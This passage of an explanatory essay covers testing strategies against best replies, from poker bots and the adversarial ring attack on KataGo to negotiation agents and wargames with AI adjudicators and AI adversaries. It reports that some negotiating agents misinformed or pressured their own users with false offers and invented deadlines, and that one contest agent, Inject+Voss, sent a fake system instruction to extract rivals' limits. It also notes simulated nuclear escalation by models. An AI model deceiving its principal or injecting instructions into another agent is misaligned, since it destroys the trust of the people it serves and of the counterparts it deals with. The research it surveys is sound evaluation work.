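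The method looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets afterwards. But it makes only legal poker moves, so on average it can't win more than the best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on what the program would lose on average to the best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Every match between the top three that year ended with a margin of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The table shows how many big blinds per hand each program lost to local best response. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

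| What the attacker could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes in every round | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, but only in the last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

All four programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to at least one version of the attack. That is over four times what a player loses by folding every hand, and more than 60 times what a strong professional wins per hand on average. The programs had saved computing time by treating similar hands as identical, and Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to this shortcut. Tournament results had not revealed the problem because the programs' opponents took the same shortcut and weren't looking for its effects.

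The table also shows how much a program's apparent exploitability depends on the search. A true best response can never do worse when it has more options, but this attacker usually won less when it could bet in every round. It bet heavily before it had learned much about the program's hand, which made the program fold in pots that would have grown. Act1 looks like the weakest program in the middle row and the strongest in the other two. Each figure is only a lower bound, so no row proves which program is the least exploitable.

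Another test shows how a failed search can mislead. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only two bet sizes. An attacker limited to those sizes lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, so the program looked safe. But an exact calculation showed that the best response using the same sizes would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand. When the researchers let the attacker use other sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40 per hand.

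### Attackers that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns to exploit a particular opponent by playing against it, so their method works in many other games. When choosing a move, their attacker samples the opponent's hidden cards from the correct range and looks several moves ahead.

The method was first tested on small games where exploitability can be computed exactly. Against players that had learned by trial and error, the attacker found 93% of the true exploitability in a tiny version of poker and 97% in a dice game. Ordinary matches revealed much less. In the poker game, a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what the best response would have won against the same opponent.

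In a larger poker game with a few fixed bet sizes, the learning attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99% and the learning attacker found 69%. Local best response assumes that the opponent will keep calling, so it does very well when that is true. An evaluator who runs both attacks and keeps whichever result is worse for the actor will miss less than one who relies on either alone.

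The learning attacker also failed against a chess program that certainly had weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained the program themselves and attacked it at several stages of its training. The attacker beat an early version but never won a game against the later ones, so it had nothing to learn from. Yet the trained program couldn't beat Stockfish at any setting above level 5, so winning replies existed and the search had missed them.

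In games like chess, exploitability can be too crude a measure. A strong player who loses to one obscure sequence of moves has the same worst-case result as a player who resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, since a flaw that takes months to find is less dangerous than one that takes an hour.

### The flaw in a superhuman Go program

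Go has no hidden information, but it is far too large for anyone to compute a best response. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, learned by playing against itself and is much better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker had access to the moves KataGo's neural network would play in any position, but not to the network's internals.

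Their first attacker won on a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The new attacker they trained against the repaired program found a flaw in how KataGo judges positions. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

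The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. A rating based on ordinary games would not have revealed the flaw in KataGo. The program had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

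People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program that strangers were running on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way. Opponents who lack the computing power to find an attack can therefore still use it, and it can work on targets that the original attacker never examined.

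### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo searched far more deeply than in the 50-game test.

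Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was the developers' approach, after at least twice as much of this training. In another, the researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. For the last, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the flaw. They then trained fresh attackers against each one:

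| Defended program | Kind of attack | Continuations the program examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' version, December 2023 | New trick | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' version, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developers' version, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, attacker from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
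| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new trick, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring, with different shapes and sizes. They look much alike to people, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo did not generalize from one to the next.

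The defences helped somewhat. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched eight times as deeply, whereas the undefended KataGo still lost most games at 10 million continuations. But an evaluator who had tested the nine-round program only against earlier attackers would have seen it win nearly every game. A repaired strategy therefore needs a new search for replies that beat it, because success against the old attack shows only that the repair works against that attack.

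In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore hope that faster ways of finding attacks would let developers train against many more of them. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while opponents probe it. That would make it harder to attack, but also harder to evaluate, because the strategy would change during the search.

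### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Security engineers judge designs in much the same way. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. This rule, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is why cryptographers publish their designs and invite others to break them. Relying only on the key's secrecy also makes it easier to recover from a theft, because a designer can replace a key in minutes, while replacing a whole system can take years.

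Exploitability rests on the same assumption. In the bluffing game, the best response uses the actor's bluffing rate, which is like the published design, but not the actor's card, which is like the key. The assumption is prudent because opponents can learn a strategy's weaknesses without access to it, as the Go expert's wins against a stranger's program show.

But the principle is too strict for plans that depend on surprise. An enemy who had read the plan for the night river crossing would move its reserves to the crossing point, so the plan would fail this test even if it were the best one available. The evaluator also has to estimate how likely the plan is to stay secret. A plan with some randomness can do better. If there are three equally good crossing points and the enemy can guard only one, the officer can draw lots at the last moment and cross unopposed two times in three, even if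 the enemy knows about the draw.

### Why observation can't confirm security

Although a break-in proves that a system was insecure, no observation can prove that a system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, says this is because security is a claim about the future with no end date.

The argument also limits what critics can establish. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That disproves any prediction of a break-in within ten years, but a critic who says only that somebody will guess the password one day can never be proved wrong. Claims that a safeguard is *necessary* have the same problem, because refuting one would take a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure. New attacks can therefore add to the list of necessary safeguards, but no evidence can remove one. An overseer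 who rejects every plan as too risky can't be proved wrong either. Asking the overseer for a reply that beats the plan, or at least a prediction with a date, makes the objection testable.

Mathematical proofs of security have the same problem, because they rely on assumptions about what an attacker can do. If a proof assumes that some calculation is too hard for any attacker, the absence of attacks can't prove that assumption, though a successful attack can disprove it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should advance as scientific theories do, with each counterexample leading to a better claim.

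HAWK, the signature scheme from the first section, relied on such an assumption. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could do it. The expert reviewers never found such a symmetry, but Claude Mythos Preview did, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Anthropic says the researcher who supervised the work was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

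The attack showed that HAWK is weaker than claimed, though the larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but small keys were much of the scheme's appeal. Other schemes in the same US effort to find quantum-resistant standards have fared worse. A laptop can break one of them, SIKE, in an hour.

### When the attackers improve

A defence that stays the same can also become weaker as attackers improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its hardest network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take over this network, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in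 every completed run without human help.

Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, only in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the attack, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

The December result doesn't mean that the models could break into any company. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. But an evaluator who had approved the network because GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break it would soon have had to withdraw that approval. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security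 Centre drew a similar lesson for real networks and told organizations to reassess their resilience now. A verdict based on a failed attack should therefore include a date and the attacker's name.

### How much a failed search is worth

Finding a reply that beats a strategy proves that the strategy can be beaten, at least under the rules of the test. Anyone can check the result by replaying the game or running the attack, regardless of who found the reply or how. A failed search shows only that the effort and tools used did not find such a reply.

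A search sometimes fails because the searcher barely tries. In its first runs against a weakened version of the AES cipher, Mythos Preview gave up and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied design. A researcher told the model that it wasn't trying because it assumed the task was impossible. After several more such messages and days of work, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed search by one of the most capable models in the world.

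The value of a failed search depends on how often the search finds flaws that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks a strategy has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If the search detects 80% of such flaws and finds none in this strategy, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 17%. If it detects only 20%, the probability falls to 44%. If a dishonest actor built the strategy to survive this particular search, the evaluator may learn almost nothing from a failed search.

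Evaluators can estimate the search's success rate by running it on strategies with known flaws, as Timbers and colleagues did in their small games. They can also plant flaws in a copy of the strategy and count how many the search finds. This guards against a cursory or badly designed search, but evaluators can only plant flaws that somebody has already thought of. Before 2022, someone testing a search on KataGo would have been unlikely to plant a weakness in handling large rings of stones.

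## Negotiation: judging a deal when the other side's limit stays secret

A company tells its purchasing agent to pay at most $100 for a machine part, and the agent buys it for $85. The $100 is the buyer's reservation price, and the seller has one too. If the seller's limit was $60, any price between $60 and $100 was acceptable to both sides. This range, called the *bargaining zone*, was then $40 wide, and the agent kept $15 of it and gave up as much as $25. If the seller's limit was $84, the zone was $16 wide and the agent kept all but $1. The *principal*, the person or company the agent bargains for, sees the same transcript in both cases.

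The transcript does contain some evidence about the seller's limit. Suppose the principal thought limits of $60 and $84 were equally likely and then sees that the seller refused an offer of $80. A seller with a limit of $84 would always refuse. If a seller with a limit of $60 would also refuse half the time, hoping for more, the refusal raises the probability of the $84 limit from 50% to 67%. As with the bet in the bluffing game, the inference depends on how often a seller with the lower limit bluffs.

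Failed negotiations are just as hard to judge. Suppose the agent can make only one offer, which the seller must take or leave. Offering $84 guarantees a deal and saves $16. Offering $60 saves $40 if the seller has the lower limit and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice if the chance of the lower limit is above 40%. At even odds, it saves $20 on average but produces no deal half the time. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

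### Why the limit rarely comes out

A seller who would accept $60 gains by appearing to need $84. The incentive continues after the sale, because a seller who admits to a low limit will get lower offers next time. A seller loses nothing by claiming the price was their limit, so the principal learns little by asking.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses a simple game to show how both sides misstate their limits. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise there is no deal. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and neither knows the other's. At equilibrium, sellers with any chance of a deal ask for two thirds of their limit plus $25, and buyers with any chance of a deal offer two thirds of theirs plus $8.33.

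A seller with a limit of $30 therefore asks for $45. A buyer with a limit of $60 offers $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. But a buyer with a limit of $50 offers only $41.67, so they don't trade, even though any price between $30 and $50 would have left both better off.

Buyers in this game earn less if they honestly offer their full limit. Against equilibrium sellers, a buyer with a limit of $60 who offers $60 gets a deal 52.5% of the time and gains an average of $4.59 per negotiation. Offering $48.33 gets a deal only 35% of the time but raises the average gain to $6.13. A principal who judged agents by completed deals would therefore prefer the honest agent, even though it earns less.

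Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that changing the rules of bargaining cannot fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller with one item and one buyer, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own limit but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two limits are independent.
- Each limit could fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and either can stay out if it expects to lose.
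- No outsider adds money.

When each side keeps its limit secret and acts in its own interest, no procedure can ensure that they trade if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

In the $0–$100 example, naming prices and splitting the difference yields the largest total gain that any procedure can achieve. The two sides trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but still capture 84% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones. For every worthwhile deal to happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average possible gain per negotiation.

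Fully efficient trade is possible in some cases that break the theorem's conditions. If the seller's limit is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with equal odds, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that trade can also be efficient if the two sides dislike risk enough. Where the theorem applies, some worthwhile deals will fail even when both agents bargain well, so a missed deal does not prove that either agent made a mistake.

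### Experiments that assign the limits

Researchers who set both sides' limits themselves can calculate how much there was to divide. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product would be. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium play.

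The models often divided the gains unevenly. When they bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model was good at reaching efficient deals, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' models, so any buyer facing it would have looked skilled. The largest influence on the split was how much the instructions said each side would lose by delaying. A principal who blames the agent for a poor share may therefore have caused it by writing those instructions.

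A competition run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins tested instructions on a much larger scale. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for AI negotiators. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice to negotiate the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The competition took place online in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. It produced 180,098 negotiations in total. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the prompt told the agent to push its own interests.

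Warm agents earned more on average because they reached more deals. Among completed deals alone, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, agents rated 100 for warmth earned about 259 more points on average than those rated 0 across all contract negotiations, but about 61 fewer across completed contracts. An evaluator who reads only signed contracts would favour the cold agents because the evaluator would not see the negotiations that failed. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in results, so a single deal is almost no evidence about either trait.

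MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the most successful agents. NegoMate, the overall winner, worked through its goals, priorities and walk-away limits before every negotiation, and it reached agreement 81% of the time. Inject+Voss sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, promising that it would not see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. A principal whose agent had given away its limit this way would see only a disappointing price unless they read the messages.

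Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic employees described earlier, used real goods. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but people exchanged goods in only one. In two of the copies, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less on average. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

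Participants gave Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they saw the results side by side, 17 ranked Opus's higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Staying involved helps the principal get a better price, but the agent may mislead or pressure them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, with and without a simulated user who could answer the agent's questions and had to approve the deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but in 14.3% of games they misinformed or pressured that user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others invented deadlines or claimed to have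 sent counteroffers that they had not sent.

This behaviour did not correlate with how much the agents earned, so a principal who checks only the price would miss it. It continued even when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", though the gain in earnings then disappeared. The simulated users couldn't see the agents' messages to each other. Automatically copying the other side's latest offer to them would have exposed the false $52.

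### Diplomacy: talk, promises and hidden plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players usually need help from others to advance, but their promises aren't binding.

In 2022, researchers at Meta described in *Science* a program called Cicero, which played the game with people in written English. Cicero first predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation, using a model trained on human games. It then adjusted the predictions to allow for self-interest:

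probability of a move ∝ *τ* × exp(*Q*/*λ*)

Here *τ* is the probability that a person would make the move, *Q* is how much the move is worth to the player, and *λ* sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose the human model gives an ally a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and breaking it is worth 0.1 more to the ally than keeping it. The predicted chance of betrayal rises to 40% if *λ* is 0.1, but only to 22% if *λ* is 1.

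Cicero chose orders that did well against these predictions. It then based its messages on those orders and on the orders it wanted its partner to give, and revised the plan as replies came in. Over 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, it averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero could have earned that score by persuading people or by moving its pieces well. To find out which, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and converted the messages into a structured form that separated proposed moves from general conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty persuading and deceiving them. Its strength was mainly tactical, so an evaluator who inferred from its wins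 that it negotiated well would have been wrong.

This kind of study is possible in Diplomacy because everyone's orders become public at the end of the turn. A broken promise is then obvious, although it may be unclear whether the player lied or changed plans. After a sale, however, nothing obliges the seller to reveal their limit.

A lack of agreements can also be misleading, since it doesn't prove that the players bargained badly. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 language models played 54 matches of a two-player war game with secret uranium stocks and free messaging. The models sent many messages and proposals, but only one match ended in an agreed peace. Peace earned each side 1 point, a win 3 and a defeat usually nothing, so an evenly matched player could expect about 1.5 points from fighting on, as long as mutual destruction was unlikely.

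### What a principal can check

The simplest safeguard is a walk-away limit enforced by a separate program. Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. A profit check would have blocked all of these contracts. But a buyer's limit of $100 allows both a price of $99 and a price of $61, so it prevents losses without showing whether the agent bargained well. The agent can also leak the limit. A principal could tell the agent that the limit is $90 and keep the real figure in the checking program, but this would lose some deals between $90 and $100.

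Comparable deals show whether $85 is an unusual price. However, the negotiators in those deals also faced hidden limits, and the record omits failed negotiations. If most buyers use agents with the same weakness, an inflated price will look normal. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. Anthropic's estimate of a $2.68 advantage for Opus sellers used 782 simulated and real transactions, far more than one person could compare.

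Several agents bargaining in parallel can provide firmer evidence. If another agent gets the same part from the same seller for $70, the seller's limit is at most $70, and the buyer who agreed to $85 paid at least $15 more than necessary. As in the search for a winning reply, this is only a lower bound on the loss, because all the agents may share a weakness that keeps even their best price well above the seller's limit.

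Project Deal could compare agents this way because it ran separate copies of the market. A real seller approached by five agents may realize that the part is in demand and hold out for a higher price. Approaching several sellers avoids this, but it doesn't reveal the winning seller's limit. If two competing sellers have limits of $60 and $84, the first only has to offer a price just below $84 to get the sale.

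The principal can also replay the negotiation against simulated sellers, setting their limit at $60 in some runs and $84 in others, to see how much the agent tends to give up in each case. This tests the agent's strategy, but it can't show which limit the real seller had.

The results also depend on whether the simulated seller bargains like the real one. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models anchored at the extremes of the bargaining zone regardless of their leverage, while people adapted to the situation. In Liang and Xu's matches between companies' strongest models, Google's kept 48% of the gains as a seller and Qwen's 27%, so the same buyer would probably score better against a simulated seller built on Qwen. Pan and colleagues found that agents behave differently when a user is involved, so the principal should take part in the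 replay as much as in the real negotiation.

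## Military planning: wargames and stand-in opponents

A military staff can't ask the enemy how it would respond to a plan, so some officers play the enemy in a *wargame*. These officers are the *red team*, or Red, and the planners are Blue. An *adjudicator*, or umpire, decides what each move achieves.

To test the night river crossing, Blue might announce that two battalions will cross at midnight. Red replies as it thinks the enemy would, perhaps by shelling the boats and sending reserves to the river. Blue responds, and the adjudicator rules on how many boats got across and when the reserves arrived. The staff plays through each stage this way, notes where the plan failed, revises it and often plays it again.

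A single game can expose a plain mistake, such as a bridge too weak for Blue's tanks. Estimating the plan's overall chances is harder. Suppose one adjudicator thinks the crossing succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy's reserves stay put and 20% if they move to the river. A second adjudicator puts these figures at 60% and 10%. This table shows how often the plan succeeds, depending on who adjudicates and how often Red moves the reserves:

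| | Red moves the reserves in 30% of games | Red moves them in 70% of games |
|---|---|---|
| First adjudicator | 62% | 38% |
| Second adjudicator | 45% | 25% |

A commander who wants at least an even chance of success would approve the plan in only one of the four cases. Playing 10,000 games with the first adjudicator and the less active Red would reduce the margin of error on the 62% to about one percentage point. But if the real enemy would move its reserves 70% of the time, 62% would still be 24 points too high.

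Red's players have usually heard Blue's plan, too. They have to act as if they don't know where Blue will cross, and if they let that knowledge affect their moves, a good surprise attack looks hopeless.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, advised President Kennedy to attack. To judge this advice, Kennedy had to predict how the Soviets would respond. In a White House meeting recorded on October 19, he asked General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, what their response would be. LeMay expected none, as long as the United States made clear that it would fight over Berlin. Kennedy answered that the Soviets couldn't let the Americans kill a lot of Russians and then do nothing.

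Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and announced it on October 22. On October 27, the Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike within two days, followed by an invasion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles, so nobody found out how the attack would have gone.

The Americans did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, which were short-range and could have been used against an invasion. A reconnaissance photograph from October 25 showed a launcher for the Luna, a rocket that could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, but the Americans had no evidence that nuclear warheads for it had arrived. The presence of these warheads became widely known only in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, told a conference in Havana that there had been nine. Soviet records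 that emerged later raised the total to 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Lunas and six bombs for aircraft. American intelligence had estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but Gribkov said there had been about 43,000.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, attended the Havana conference. He said afterwards that nobody should believe the United States would have held back its own nuclear weapons if Soviet ones had hit its troops.

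In the Cuban Missile Crisis, a red team that relied on American intelligence would have defended Cuba with about a quarter of the real garrison and no tactical nuclear warheads. More discussion would not have revealed the warheads. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, reports that Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 recorded hours. An imaginative Red player might have assumed that the photographed launcher was nuclear-armed, but the adjudicator would then have had to decide whether to allow that assumption.

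Even a full inventory of the weapons would not have been enough to predict the Soviet response. Gribkov said that the Soviet commander in Cuba had authority to use the Lunas against an invasion. But Moscow sent telegrams on October 22 and October 27 ordering him not to use nuclear weapons without permission. Nobody can know whether he would have obeyed that order once American troops were ashore.

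### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

In the 1820s, umpires in Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame, used tables and dice to settle moves. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgment instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. Epstein (2026) recounts this history in *Thumb on the scale* and compares the methods wargamers use today, following a handbook from the US Naval War College.

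Under *rigid* adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. If Red shells the boats, the umpire looks up the weight of fire in a table and finds that a third of them sink. Under *free* adjudication, the umpire decides from professional judgment and experience. Under *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules supply a result and the lead adjudicator may change it, for example by reducing the loss from a third of the boats to a quarter because of fog.

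Rigid rules leave less room for the umpire's biases, but they don't cover moves that the designers never considered. Under free adjudication, the umpire can rule on any move, but the result depends on one person's view of how war works.

Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a professional working group on the validity of wargames, argues that the adjudicator is never an impartial controller. Epstein reports that Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the *dominant player*, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. If the adjudicator rules that Red's reserves got lost in the dark, both sides must play on as if they did, however well Red had placed them. Downes-Martin therefore wants analysts to study the adjudicators' behaviour as closely as the players'. He also values the reasoning behind the players' decisions more than the decisions themselves.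 According to Epstein, the working group was worried about games that look sound but mislead the commander who relies on them.

### Asking the same adjudicator twice

Epstein used AI models as adjudicators to test how much rulings depend on the method used to reach them. The test covered 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. In the exercise, a player states the odds that an action will work, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls from the original games and changed only the adjudicator.

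In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments and resources added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

Epstein then had the same AI judges rule on all the actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed from success to failure or the reverse:

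| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Any judge that starts from a rulebook number should vary less, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. Suppose the river crossing depends on five rulings, each with the same independent chance of changing on a rerun. At least one ruling would change in 14% of reruns if that chance is 3%, and in 58% if it is 16%. Epstein did not test this directly, because the players' later actions in the experiment stayed the same whatever the judge ruled.

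Under free adjudication, replacing Opus with Gemini as the AI judge changed 17.5% of outcomes, only about three percentage points more than rerunning the same judge. Nine games are too few to be sure that this small difference is real.

A panel of four AI judges, using the median of their ratings, reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes therefore rose by only eight, and an auditor who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of the changes. But one of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often that finding appeared.

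Epstein measured whether outcomes stayed the same on a rerun, not whether they were correct. A judge that always ruled in the planner's favour would be perfectly stable. The rulebook in this exercise was also perfectly stable, but it set the target from the player's own estimate of the odds, so a player who claimed a 90% chance instead of 60% would have faced a target of 3 instead of 9. The free judges gave that estimate much less weight, so an overconfident planner would have found them harder to exploit. The rigid tables in professional wargames avoid this problem because they don't use the player's estimate.

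Wargamers have several remedies for bad rulings, such as recording the reason for each ruling, rotating the adjudicators and using a panel. Some also treat disagreement within the panel as a warning that a ruling is doubtful, but in Epstein's test the spread of the four judges' ratings did not identify the fragile rulings.

### Language models as the enemy

Language models can play Red in addition to adjudicating. Keelin Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tests an AI-powered adversary in a NATO wargame set in the Arctic. Military interest in AI has largely focused on tools that help commanders decide, and Wolfe finds that far less attention has gone to whether AI can play a realistic enemy.

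Early results were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts in some way. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did, so a staff that wanted to test a plan against both a cautious enemy and a reckless one would have faced much the same opponent each time.

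Payne's study used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was accidental.

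GPT-5.2 showed restraint in crises without a deadline and lost all four games, but it won six out of eight when there was a deadline. On Payne's scale, 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack on the next turn, which was the last. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 as Red only in open-ended crises would probably have made the same mistake as Gemini. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

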